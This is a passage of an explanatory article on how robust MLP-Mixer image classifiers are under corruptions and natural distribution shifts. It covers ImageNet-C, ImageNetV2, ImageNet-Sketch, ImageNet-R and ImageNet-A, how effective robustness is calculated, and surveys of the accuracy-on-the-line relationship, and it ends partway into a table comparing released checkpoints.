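# Effective robustness of MLP-Mixers under image corruptions and natural distribution shift

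## MLP-Mixers, shifted test sets and how effective robustness is calculated

An MLP-Mixer, or Mixer, is an image classification network built almost entirely from multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small stacks of fully connected layers. It uses neither convolution nor attention, the two operations most image classifiers rely on. Tolstikhin, Houlsby and colleagues at Google Research presented the design in *MLP-Mixer* (2021) as evidence that convolution and attention are each sufficient for good image classification, but neither is necessary.

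A network's inductive bias, or prior, is the tendency of its design to favour some solutions over others. The inductive bias of a convolutional network suits photographs because the network combines information from small neighbourhoods of pixels and processes a pattern the same way wherever it appears. A Mixer has less of this structure built in and has to learn more of it from data. It might therefore pick up accidental regularities in its training set and fail more often when the images change, but it might also avoid weaknesses that convolutional networks share, such as their reliance on texture.

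The standard benchmark is ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, with 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images. A model's clean accuracy is the share of validation images for which its top guess is correct. Its shifted accuracy is the same share on a test set whose images differ systematically from ImageNet's, for instance photographs with artificial fog or cartoons of the same objects. Nearly every classifier does worse on the shifted set. To tell whether a Mixer does worse than expected for its clean accuracy, we need a way to predict shifted accuracy from clean accuracy.

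### How a Mixer processes an image

One example is Mixer-B/16, the base-size model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of 196 patches. The same linear projection turns each patch's pixel values into a vector of 768 features, or channels. The result is a table X with 196 rows, one per patch, and 768 columns, one per channel. Every later layer takes in and outputs a table of this shape.

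Twelve layers follow, each with its own weights. A layer first runs a token-mixing MLP down the columns ("token" is another word for patch) and then a channel-mixing MLP along the rows:

$$U_{*,i} = X_{*,i} + W_2\,\sigma\big(W_1\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(X)_{*,i}\big), \quad i = 1,\dots,768$$

$$Y_{j,*} = U_{j,*} + W_4\,\sigma\big(W_3\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(U)_{j,*}\big), \quad j = 1,\dots,196$$

Column i of X lists the values of a single channel at all 196 locations. The matrix W₁ (384 × 196) maps that list to 384 hidden units, the nonlinearity σ acts on each unit separately, and W₂ (196 × 384) maps the units back to 196 locations. Information passes between patches only in this step. The channel-mixing MLP then works on each patch separately, expanding its 768 features to 3,072 with W₃ and reducing them to 768 with W₄. LayerNorm rescales the features of each patch to a common mean and spread. The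 terms X and U at the front of each equation are skip connections, which add each step's input to the output of its MLP. After the last layer, the network averages the 196 rows into one vector, and a linear classifier turns that vector into a score for each class.

With these shapes, each layer has about 150,000 token-mixing weights and about 4.7 million channel-mixing weights, so only about 3% of the model's 59 million parameters are used to combine information between patches.

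A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, which assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. The token-mixing MLP makes neither assumption at the scale of patches. It has a separate weight for each of the 196 locations, it links opposite corners as directly as neighbours, and a unit that detects a shape in one place need not detect it in another. Mixer also does not use the pyramid structure of most convolutional networks, in which deeper layers have fewer locations and more channels.

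A Mixer's prior is weaker than that of a typical convolutional network, but it still includes a good deal of structure. Cutting the image into patches groups neighbouring pixels, which is a coarse form of locality, and the published code implements the patch projection as a convolution. The channel-mixing MLP applies the same weights at every location. Mixers also use skip connections and normalisation, which are standard in modern networks. Tolstikhin and colleagues note that a Mixer can even be described as a very special convolutional network, with 1 × 1 filters for channel mixing and image-sized filters, shared by all channels, for token mixing. That sharing is stricter than in most convolutional networks, but accuracy did not noticeably improve when the team gave each channel its own token-mixing MLP.

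A vision transformer (ViT) also cuts the image into patches and applies an MLP to each, but it mixes patches by self-attention, which computes from the image how much each patch contributes to every other. A ViT needs added position embeddings, while a Mixer doesn't because its token-mixing weights are already tied to fixed locations. The computation a ViT needs grows with the square of the number of patches, while a Mixer's grows linearly.

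An experiment with scrambled images shows how large the difference in priors is. Tolstikhin and colleagues trained a Mixer-B/16 and a version of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on images with the patches reordered and the pixels within each patch permuted, using the same permutation for every image. The Mixer learned exactly as well as on intact images, while the ResNet's accuracy dropped significantly. When they permuted pixels across the whole image, which also destroys the patches, the Mixer's accuracy fell by about 45% and the ResNet's by about 75%. The Mixer's loss is a fair indication of how strong a prior the patches alone provide.

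A Mixer's trained weights can be more structured than its design requires. In the first token-mixing layers of a Mixer trained on a very large dataset, some hidden units covered the entire image and others only small regions. Many units formed pairs of opposite phase, as filters in convolutional networks do. Heavy data augmentation (random alteration of the training images) strongly influenced this structure, so the model's prior depends on the training procedure as well as the architecture.

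Similar networks appeared within days of the first. *Are we ready for a new paradigm shift?* (2021) surveys this family of networks, including ResMLP, which reduces the token-mixing MLP to a single fully connected layer and replaces layer normalisation with a simpler rescaling.

### Training from scratch, pretraining and fine-tuning

Training from scratch starts from random weights and uses only ImageNet's 1.3 million images. Pretraining means training first on another, usually larger, collection, and fine-tuning means continuing on ImageNet from the pretrained weights. Tolstikhin and colleagues used ImageNet-21k, with 14 million images in 21,000 classes, and JFT-300M, a private Google collection of 300 million images in 18,000 classes, for pretraining. Fine-tuning often uses bigger images, which have more patches and therefore require larger token-mixing matrices, an adjustment specific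 to Mixers. The team filled the larger matrices with copies of the trained ones along the diagonal.

Two released sets of Mixer-B/16 weights, called checkpoints, have the same architecture but can differ in robustness because they were trained on different data. Even clean accuracy depends heavily on the data. Trained from scratch on ImageNet for 300 epochs with strong augmentation, Mixer-B/16 reached 76.4% and ViT-B/16 reached 79.7%. Their final training losses were very similar, so the Mixer had overfitted more. Pretraining on larger datasets raises the Mixer's accuracy considerably.

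### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes synthetic shifts, which modify existing images, from natural distribution shifts, which consist of unmodified images collected in a different way. Of the five test sets below, only ImageNet-C is synthetic.

| Test set | Images | Classes | Content |
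|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | the validation images in 75 corrupted versions | 1,000 | noise, blur, weather and digital damage |
| ImageNetV2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | new photographs, selected by ImageNet's procedure |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 50,000 | 1,000 | black-and-white sketches |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 | 200 | paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 | 200 | photographs that ResNet-50s misclassified |

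*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. Three corruptions add noise, four blur the image, and four imitate snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness. The other four alter contrast, stretch small regions, pixelate the image or compress it as a JPEG. Where possible, the software varies the effect between images, so each photograph gets a different pattern of fog, for example. The protocol allows ordinary augmentation in training but discourages training on the test corruptions.

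Some corruptions are harder than others, and Hendrycks and Dietterich adjust for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. With E for the error rate on corruption c at severity s,

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c} \mathrm{CE}_c .$$

The mean corruption error (mCE) usually appears as a percentage, and lower is better. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that its error rate on corrupted images averages 76.7% of AlexNet's, not that it misclassifies 76.7% of those images.

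The mCE does not adjust for clean accuracy. ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet 43.5%, so a lower mCE might reflect only higher clean accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error from its corrupted errors before dividing. By that measure, robustness did not improve from AlexNet to ResNet and if anything declined slightly.

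Published ImageNet-C figures do not always come from the same test. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports a plain average error next to the mCE and warns that papers have used slightly different pipelines. Taori and colleagues ran most corruptions both in memory and from the stored files, because the JPEG compression of the stored files can change accuracy significantly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) uses 19 corruptions instead of 15 and draws random subsets of 100,000 images. A difference of a point or so between two papers may therefore come from the test setup rather than the models. Readers who want to compare accuracies also cannot convert an mCE back into average accuracy without AlexNet's error rate on each corruption.

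### The four natural shifts

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the four shifts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original procedure as closely as possible, collecting Flickr photographs from a similar period and paying at least ten online workers to judge whether each image showed its class. They built three versions, each with ten images per class. The most commonly used version, MatchedFrequency, matches the rate at which workers had selected ImageNet's own validation images, and models lost an average of 11.8 points of accuracy on it. The average loss was 3.2 points on Threshold0.7, which includes only images selected by at least 70% of workers. On TopImages, which contains the most frequently selected images, average accuracy rose by 2.1 points. All three versions contain correctly labelled photographs from the same pool,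 so a result on "ImageNetV2" is hard to interpret without knowing which version was used. Each version has 10,000 images, so chance can move a model's measured accuracy by up to a point in either direction.

ImageNet-Sketch is a far larger shift. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, searched Google Images for "sketch of" each class name, restricted the results to black and white, and removed irrelevant pictures by hand. They aimed for 50 sketches in each of the 1,000 classes and, where too few remained, added flipped and rotated copies. AlexNet classified only 12% of the set correctly.

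ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions) covers more styles than ImageNet-Sketch. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) gathered cartoons, graffiti, origami, sculptures, tattoos, plush toys and video-game images, mainly from Flickr. Online workers filtered the images, and graduate students then checked the labels. ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings, so a network trained only on ImageNet has seen few of them. A network pretrained on images from the web may have seen more, so its high score on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch may partly reflect familiarity with drawings.

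ImageNet-A consists of ordinary photographs that are hard for a particular network. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded images from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They discarded an image if any crop was classified correctly, or if either network gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. They then limited how often the same confusion could recur and selected clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, 81,413 images were downloaded, 8,925 remained after the ResNet filter, 1,452 remained after the limit on repeated confusions, and 80 made the final set. They estimate human accuracy on the final set at about 90%.

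This filter biases any comparison with a ResNet, because two equally good networks make partly different mistakes. The filter removed the pictures that ResNet-50 classified correctly but kept many that another network would have classified correctly, so the other network scores higher on ImageNet-A even if it is no more robust in general. A Mixer's lead over ResNet-50 on this set is therefore weak evidence of greater robustness. The images are still largely hard for other designs, since DenseNet-121, a different convolutional network, reached only about 2% accuracy.

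The filter also bends the relation between clean and shifted accuracy. Taori and colleagues found that models with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 score close to chance (0.5% for 200 classes) on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's clean accuracy, each additional percentage point brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. They fitted separate lines on the two sides of the bend. A Mixer-B/16 trained from scratch has almost the same clean accuracy as ResNet-50, so it falls near the bend, where a small error in its clean accuracy can shift its predicted ImageNet-A accuracy by several points.

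ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each cover 200 ImageNet classes, and clean accuracy should be measured on the same 200, because classification is much easier with fewer and more distinct classes. ResNet-50's error rate is 23.9% on the full validation set, 7.9% on the validation images from ImageNet-R's classes, and 63.9% on ImageNet-R itself. Its accuracy therefore drops by 56 points when the classes match, but comparing against the full validation set would give a drop of only 40. Ordinary classifiers also reach about 90% accuracy on clean images of ImageNet-A's classes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* takes the stricter approach of using the matching validation images as the clean baseline and restricting the model's predictions to the 200 classes on both sets.

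### From shifted accuracy to effective robustness

Neither accuracy on a shifted test set nor the drop from clean accuracy separates the effect of the shift from the general quality of the classifier. The ViT-B/16 above was already three points ahead of the Mixer on clean images, so it would probably score higher on ImageNet-Sketch even if the change of style affected both networks equally. In an example from Taori and colleagues, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%, so the second loses far more accuracy but still scores higher on the shifted set.

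Effective robustness makes the separation with the help of other models. Across many classifiers, shifted accuracy follows clean accuracy closely enough for one to predict the other. The prediction works best on the logit scale, which replaces an accuracy p with ln(p/(1 − p)) and so spreads out values near 0 and 1, where a single point represents more progress than it does in the middle. The calculation begins with a straight line through a set of reference models:

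$$\mathrm{logit}(\text{shifted}) = a + b\,\mathrm{logit}(\text{clean}).$$

This is the baseline line. For a new model with clean accuracy x, the line gives a predicted shifted accuracy β(x), converted back from logits to an ordinary accuracy. The effective robustness ρ of a model f is the remainder:

$$\rho(f) = \text{shifted}(f) - \beta(\text{clean}(f)), \qquad \beta(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b\,\mathrm{logit}(x))}} .$$

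Suppose the reference models give a = −0.6 and b = 0.9, and a hypothetical Mixer has a clean accuracy of 76% and a shifted accuracy of 58%. The logit of 0.76 is 1.153, so the line predicts a shifted logit of 0.9 × 1.153 − 0.6 = 0.437, which corresponds to an accuracy of 60.8%. The Mixer's effective robustness is 58 − 60.8 = −2.8 points, meaning it loses more accuracy than the line predicts from its clean accuracy. If it had scored 60.8% on the shifted images, its effective robustness would be zero, even though its accuracy would still be more than 15 points lower than on clean images.

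Taori and colleagues define relative robustness as a model's shifted accuracy after a change in training minus its shifted accuracy before the change. Suppose that stronger augmentation takes the invented Mixer to 72% clean and 57% shifted accuracy. The line now predicts 56.2%, so effective robustness has risen from −2.8 to +0.8 points. Relative robustness is −1 point, because shifted accuracy fell from 58%. The two measures also disagree in practice. On one set of video frames, networks trained against deliberately deceptive perturbations had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, yet the ResNet-50s among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points. Relative robustness suits questions about a training change, such as whether pretraining helps a given Mixer. It is of little use for comparing architectures, because a Mixer is not a modified version of some original ResNet.

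A simpler measure is the ratio of shifted to clean accuracy, which *Interpreting CLIP* (Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2023) reports alongside effective robustness. The ratio does not remove the influence of clean accuracy. For example, if two models lie exactly on the invented line, one with 76% clean accuracy keeps 80% of it under the shift, while one with 56.5% keeps only 73%.

Effective robustness depends on the reference models used to fit the baseline. Taori and colleagues fitted their line to 78 networks, from AlexNet to EfficientNet, that had been trained only on ImageNet's standard training set and without special measures for robustness. These networks are convolutional, so a Mixer's distance from the line measures how its accuracy under shift differs from that expected of a convolutional network with the same clean accuracy. Taori and colleagues caution that for other shifts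 the baseline might depend on more than clean accuracy, for example on architecture. Because a single checkpoint can't show whether Mixers follow a line of their own, testing this would take several Mixers at different levels of clean accuracy.

The choice of clean test set affects effective robustness too. Crabbé and colleagues cite work by Shi and others (2023) that also used a different image collection, YFCC-15M, as the reference instead of ImageNet. With that reference, no model, including CLIP, was significantly more robust than the rest. CLIP is a family of networks trained on images with captions, and its models are far above the line when ImageNet is the reference.

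Small values should be interpreted with caution because ordinary convolutional networks also scatter around the line. On ImageNetV2, in Taori and colleagues' collection, GoogLeNet is at +1.0 points, ResNet-18 at +0.5 and VGG-16 at −0.3, so a Mixer half a point below the line would be unremarkable. The size of the departure that a point represents also varies between test sets. A shift of 0.1 on the logit scale changes accuracy by about 2.4 points when accuracy is near 60% but by only half a point when it is near 5%, so small deficits on the hardest sets can correspond to a sizeable departure from the trend.

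Effective robustness can differ between checkpoints of the same architecture. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) calculated it after each epoch of fine-tuning. In pretrained networks, it rose and then declined, even as accuracy on both the clean and shifted test sets kept improving.

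## What large collections of models show about the line

A Mixer's distance from the baseline is informative only if other networks stay close to that line. Most of the evidence that they do comes from two studies of large numbers of classifiers. Many of these models differ in architecture, training recipe and data at once, so a model's position relative to the line does not by itself show which of these is responsible.

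### Taori and colleagues' ImageNet models

Taori and colleagues ran 204 networks under 213 test conditions. They count 78 standard networks that define the baseline line, 86 with a measure intended to increase robustness, and 30 trained on far more data than ImageNet provides, although these counts add up to 194, not 204. The robustness measures include adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered to cause errors, several kinds of data augmentation, and smoothing filters that make a convolutional network less sensitive to small displacements of the image. The natural shifts include ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, two collections of video frames, and ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes and poses. An appendix adds ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch.

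The team refitted each test set's line to 1,000 random resamples of the standard networks to see how much it depends on the choice of networks. The ImageNetV2 line hardly moved. AlexNet, with 56.5% clean accuracy, is 0.3 points below that line, and an EfficientNet-B7 with 84.7% is 0.1 points above it. Seven years of architectural progress thus raised clean and ImageNetV2 accuracy together and left effective robustness almost unchanged.

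Most of the techniques meant to improve robustness did not change effective robustness much either. The table gives results from Taori and colleagues' appendix for versions of ResNet-50. CutMix pastes part of one training image into another, AugMix blends several distorted copies of an image, and DeepAugment distorts images by passing them through a deliberately damaged image-processing network.

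| ResNet-50 trained with | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy on corruptions (%) | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard recipe | 76.1 | 41.6 | −0.8 |
| CutMix | 78.6 | 44.7 | −1.1 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 50.8 | −0.5 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 75.8 | 58.3 | −0.1 |
| adversarial training | 62.4 | 32.4 | +0.5 |
| additional Instagram images | 81.2 | 54.0 | +1.4 |

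DeepAugment and AugMix together add almost 17 points on corrupted images, but the network stays on the ImageNetV2 line. Across all the non-standard models, effective robustness on corruptions has a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 and 0.02 with that on ImageNet-A. A Mixer's ImageNet-C result is therefore a poor guide to how it will do on differently collected photographs.

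Effective robustness to some individual corruptions predicts natural robustness better than the average across corruptions does. For example, effective robustness to brightness changes has a correlation of 0.56 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2. But a ResNet-50 trained on images with altered brightness gained no effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so the correlation does not show how to make networks more robust. Training on one corruption also did little to improve robustness to most others.

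Renditions are an exception to this pattern. On ImageNet-R, the ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix is 10.2 points above the line. An adversarially trained network with extra denoising layers is 22.7 points above it, and is also 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than the corresponding ordinary network. Neither used images beyond ImageNet. The training recipe alone can therefore move a network far from the ImageNet-R line. This matters for Mixers because they are usually trained with much stronger augmentation than the older networks that define the line.

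Training on more data was the only change that improved effective robustness on several natural shifts, but it did not do so consistently. ResNeXt networks (a variant of ResNet) trained on a billion Instagram images are about 1.5 points above the ImageNetV2 line and as much as 29 points above the ImageNet-R line. However, these images may include many drawings and other renditions, and Taori and colleagues could not establish how many. Even on ImageNetV2, the gains are small compared with the accuracy lost. The most accurate network in the collection, an EfficientNet also trained on 300 million unlabelled images, loses 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, where the line predicts a loss of 8.6.

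Results are mixed for models trained on JFT-300M and ImageNet-21k, the two datasets that Tolstikhin and colleagues used to pretrain Mixers. A ResNet-101 trained on JFT-300M is 0.2 points below the ImageNetV2 line. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet-21k classes is 2.1 points above the line, but all five ResNets from Google's Big Transfer project, pretrained on the full dataset, are 0.3 to 1.4 points below it. The number of extra images does not determine effective robustness, and a pretrained Mixer could fall on either side of the line.

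### Miller and colleagues' wider range of tasks and models

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, asked whether the pattern was limited to ImageNet and convolutional networks. They trained about 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations on them and many of their intermediate checkpoints. Most evaluations used CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, and its replacement test sets. Other tasks included identifying land use in satellite images, identifying animals in photographs from automatic cameras, and estimating the position and orientation of rendered objects. The study used the probit scale, which is almost the same as the logit scale for this purpose.

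R² is the share of the variation in rescaled shifted accuracy that the line accounts for. An R² of 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line.

| Shift | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2 (a repeat of the collection procedure) | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 to CINIC-10 (images from ImageNet) | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same images with fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 0.996 | 219 |
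| satellite images, later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| rendered objects, new background textures | 0.975 | 39 |
| wildlife cameras, new locations, pretrained models | 0.881 | 66 |
| wildlife cameras, new locations, trained from scratch | 0.536 | 63 |

On CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and the fog images, the team also varied one factor at a time. Changing a network's depth, learning rate or regularisation, stopping its training early, or training it on a small random part of CIFAR-10 moved it along the line but not off it. The amount of data from the original source therefore had no effect on effective robustness in these experiments, though using data from a different source sometimes had one. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the task stayed on the ordinary line for CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, but followed a different line for the wildlife cameras. For the wildlife cameras, the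 strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) during fine-tuning also affected the relationship.

The line fits poorly on Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from a hospital that did not contribute training data. Networks with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. The R² was 0.40, and averaging ten training runs of each model left it at 0.39, so random variation between runs was not the main cause of the poor fit. Training with random colour changes that imitate differences in staining raised the R² to 0.77.

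Miller and colleagues suspect that near-duplicates contribute to the scatter, because the tissue images come from only 50 slides. In a CIFAR-10 simulation, filling the test sets with altered copies of a few images made the fit much worse, while doing the same to the training set had less effect. The relationship was also much weaker in an earlier version of the wildlife data, where pictures from the same burst could appear in both the training set and the ordinary test set.

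Results for corruptions were also mixed. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under fog and brightness changes followed a line closely, but ordinary Gaussian noise gave an R² of only 0.44. Noise with the same covariance as the images, which makes neighbouring pixels change together, raised the R² to 0.93. The paper's simplified mathematical model had predicted this difference. Many corruptions followed a line more closely on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and the study does not explain why.

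Wenzel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, extended the comparison to 172 pairs of data sets and more than 31,000 fine-tuned networks. Clean accuracy was the best single predictor of shifted accuracy, but the relationship depended heavily on the data set, and conclusions from earlier studies held only on some of the tasks. A good linear fit on ImageNetV2 therefore does not guarantee one on other test sets, so the fit needs to be checked on each.

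### How good the line is on each ImageNet test set

R² can be high even when a single model falls far enough from the line to matter. It measures the scatter around the line relative to the spread of accuracies across all models, so adding very weak and very strong classifiers raises it even if the scatter stays the same. For judging one Mixer, it is more useful to know how much accuracy under shift varies among ordinary networks with the same clean accuracy.

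On ImageNetV2, the standard networks in Taori and colleagues' results are within about one point of the line. Some of this scatter is not due to architecture. Five ResNet-50s that different groups trained on ImageNet, with clean accuracies between 75.5% and 76.1%, range from 0.8 points below the line to 0.3 points above it. A Mixer would have to be well over a point from the line before its design became a likely explanation for the gap.

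The widely used ResNet-50 from the PyTorch library is 0.8 points below the line. A Mixer that beats it by half a point on ImageNetV2 at equal clean accuracy is still slightly below the line, so comparisons with this checkpoint can make another network look more robust than it is.

Models with similar clean accuracy differ much more on corrupted images than on ImageNetV2. VGG-19 with batch normalisation and the mobile version of NASNet, two convolutional networks, have clean accuracies of 74.2% and 74.1%. Their average accuracies on corrupted images are 37.9% and 44.8%, a gap of almost 7 points, although their effective robustness on ImageNetV2 differs by only half a point. At 79% clean accuracy, the standard networks range from 43.3% to 52.1% on corruptions. There is still a strong upward trend over the full range of models, but a Mixer three or four points off that trend would be no more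 unusual than many convolutional networks.

A Mixer-B/16 trained from scratch has a clean accuracy of 76.4%. The standard networks with similar clean accuracy (75.8% to 76.6%) score from 41.6% to 45.5% on corruptions, and the PyTorch ResNet-50 is again at the bottom of the range. These averages cover more corruptions than the official 15, so they are not directly comparable with published ImageNet-C scores.

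Standard networks also broadly follow a line on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. However, networks trained only on ImageNet with DeepAugment or adversarial training can be 10 or 20 points away from the ImageNet-R line. If a Mixer is several points above or below the line, the reason might be its augmentation rather than its lack of convolution. A fair comparison on these two sets needs a convolutional network trained with the same recipe as the Mixer.

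No single line fits ImageNet-A because the trend bends at ResNet-50's accuracy, and each of the two lines used instead is fitted to only some of the standard networks. Robustness measures applied to ResNet-50 had little effect on its ImageNet-A accuracy, but this result is hard to interpret because the dataset was filtered against ResNet-50s.

| Test set | How well standard networks follow a line | What a Mixer's departure could mean |
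|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | almost exactly, within about 1 point | a gap well over 1 point would be unusual |
| ImageNet-Sketch | broadly | the recipe is a likely alternative explanation |
| ImageNet-R | broadly, but some recipes add 10 points or more | the recipe is a likely alternative explanation |
| ImageNet-C | loosely, with gaps of 7 to 9 points at equal clean accuracy | a gap of a few points is ordinary |
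| ImageNet-A | in two pieces that meet at ResNet-50 | very little near the bend |

The other natural shifts fall between these cases. Taori and colleagues report an R² of 0.95 for ObjectNet and for one set of video frames. They report 0.83 for the other set of video frames, whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

### Evidence for networks unlike those on the line

None of these ImageNet models is an all-MLP network such as Mixer or ResMLP. Taori and colleagues published their study in 2020, before the first Mixer, and every network they list is convolutional. Miller and colleagues added two CLIP models, several ResNets trained without labels, many weak ResNets and four older kinds of classifier. The only vision transformer is one of the CLIP models, which learned from 400 million captioned images instead of ImageNet. The finding that architecture doesn't affect effective robustness on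 ImageNet therefore comes almost entirely from comparisons between convolutional networks, which all share the locality and position-independence that a Mixer partly gives up.

Older classifiers provide some indirect evidence. On CIFAR-10, Miller and colleagues tested ridge regression, support vector machines, random forests and nearest-neighbour methods that work directly on pixel values. These methods ignore how pixels are arranged, so they would do equally well if every image's pixels were shuffled in the same way. In that respect their prior is weaker than that of a Mixer, which loses accuracy when shuffling destroys its patches. They still follow the same line as convolutional networks on CIFAR-10.1, CIFAR-10.2, CINIC-10 and STL-10, with an R² above 0.99 on each.

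This makes it less likely that a weak prior alone would move a Mixer off the line under a mild shift. The evidence from ImageNet is thinner. The older methods have low accuracy there, and they fall near the line for ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and one set of video frames, but not for ObjectNet, ImageNet-A or the other video set. A classifier that gets most clean images wrong also has little room to show an unusual pattern of errors on harder ones. Neither group of models on the line combines a fairly weak prior with high accuracy, as a Mixer does.

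Miller and colleagues conjecture that, for models trained in the ordinary way on the original training set alone, accuracy on a shift such as ImageNetV2 is within one percentage point of a fixed function of clean accuracy. A Mixer trained from scratch on ImageNet meets this condition, so a reliable gap of more than a point would count against the conjecture. They already knew that a model can be moved off the line artificially by replacing some of its answers with random guesses. This lowers both accuracies in proportion, which traces a curve instead of a straight line on the rescaled axes.

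### Newer surveys and a criticism of the test sets

The more recent survey *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) covers many architectures that the first two studies lacked. It evaluated 326 publicly available ImageNet models on nine properties, including robustness to corruptions and to changes of domain. It measured corruption robustness as accuracy on ImageNet-C divided by clean accuracy. For changes of domain, it combined the same ratio for ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and three sets that replace an object's normal texture or reduce the object to edges or a silhouette.

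Their comparison of architectures suggests that architecture affects robustness. They matched convolutional networks from 2020 or later with transformers of almost the same size, balancing the two groups across training methods. Both groups averaged 81% clean accuracy. The transformers retained 69% of that accuracy under corruption and 62% under changes of domain, compared with 62% and 54% for the convolutional networks. A ratio normally favours the more accurate model, but this cannot explain much of the difference because the average accuracies were equal. The transformers' advantage on ImageNet-C is roughly 6 percentage points.

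Hesse and colleagues advise caution because this comparison controls fewer factors than their others. Training recipes can have effects at least as large. Hesse and colleagues also compared 19 standard models with the same architectures trained for 600 epochs under a newer recipe called A1. With A1, clean accuracy rose from 79% to 80%, but the share retained fell from 52% to 31% under changes of domain and from 50% to 6% under corruption. The drop under corruption is so extreme that it needs independent confirmation. If even the smaller of these effects is typical, a modest difference in recipe between the two groups could account for the transformers' lead.

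The survey also suggests that training data affects robustness, though not equally across architectures. Transformers trained on ImageNet-21k retained 69% of their accuracy under changes of domain, compared with 61% for those trained on ImageNet alone. Convolutional networks retained 60% with either training set. The main architectural comparisons cover convolutional networks, transformers, networks with a modified linear layer and models trained on images with text. They give no separate result for all-MLP networks, so the survey shows that architecture families may differ, but not how Mixers compare with the others.

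Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular benchmarks on which accuracy follows a line are unsuitable for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. Such correlations, like the one between an object and its usual background, help on the training data but don't hold elsewhere. A test set can reveal a model's reliance on them only if the shift changes them enough for that reliance to lower accuracy. Under the conditions Salaudeen and colleagues derive, clean and shifted accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation, because the shortcut that helps on one set hurts on the other.

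The line still describes how accuracies are related, but the criticism limits what a Mixer's position on it can show. A Mixer could rely on different spurious correlations from a ResNet and still match its accuracy on ImageNetV2, because ImageNetV2's photographs were collected by almost the same procedure as ImageNet's and probably preserve most of those correlations. ImageNet-Sketch removes colour and much of the usual texture and background, so it is a better test for such a difference, even though accuracies on it follow a line less closely.

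## Tests of released Mixers trained on ImageNet alone

The networks used to fit the baseline include no Mixer, but Google released trained Mixer weights in May 2021, and other groups soon ran them on shifted test sets. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (Morrison, Gilby and colleagues, 2021) concluded that Mixers perform about as well as convolutional networks on ImageNet-C. *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (Benz, Ham and colleagues, 2021) found Mixers more robust to corruptions than convolutional networks of comparable clean accuracy. *Out of Distribution Performance of State of Art Vision Model* (Rahman and Lee, 2023) tested 58 models on several natural shifts, and its Mixer did poorly on renditions and sketches. None of the three calculated effective robustness, but their figures allow a rough estimate.

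### Training data of the public checkpoints

Many researchers load Mixer weights through timm, Ross Wightman's library of image models. Its names for the two Mixers that sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes end in "goog_in21k_ft_in1k", which stands for pretraining by Google on ImageNet-21k followed by fine-tuning on ImageNet. Hugging Face's *Model card for mixer_l16_224.goog_in21k_ft_in1k* gives this history for the large model, Mixer-L/16. The title of Hugging Face's page for the base model, *mixer_b16_224.goog_in21k_ft_in1k*, has the same ending. If the label were right, the extra data could explain any distance between these Mixers and the baseline.

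The label is almost certainly wrong, because the weights have the accuracy of Mixers trained from scratch. MMPretrain, another library, converted the same weights from timm, and its Mixer page lists them as "From scratch". The table compares clean accuracies (in %) from the original Mixer paper with later measurements of the public weights.

| Model | Published, from scratch | Published, pretrained on ImageNet-21k | MMPretrain | Benz and colleagues | Morrison and colleagues |
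|---|---|---|---|---|---|
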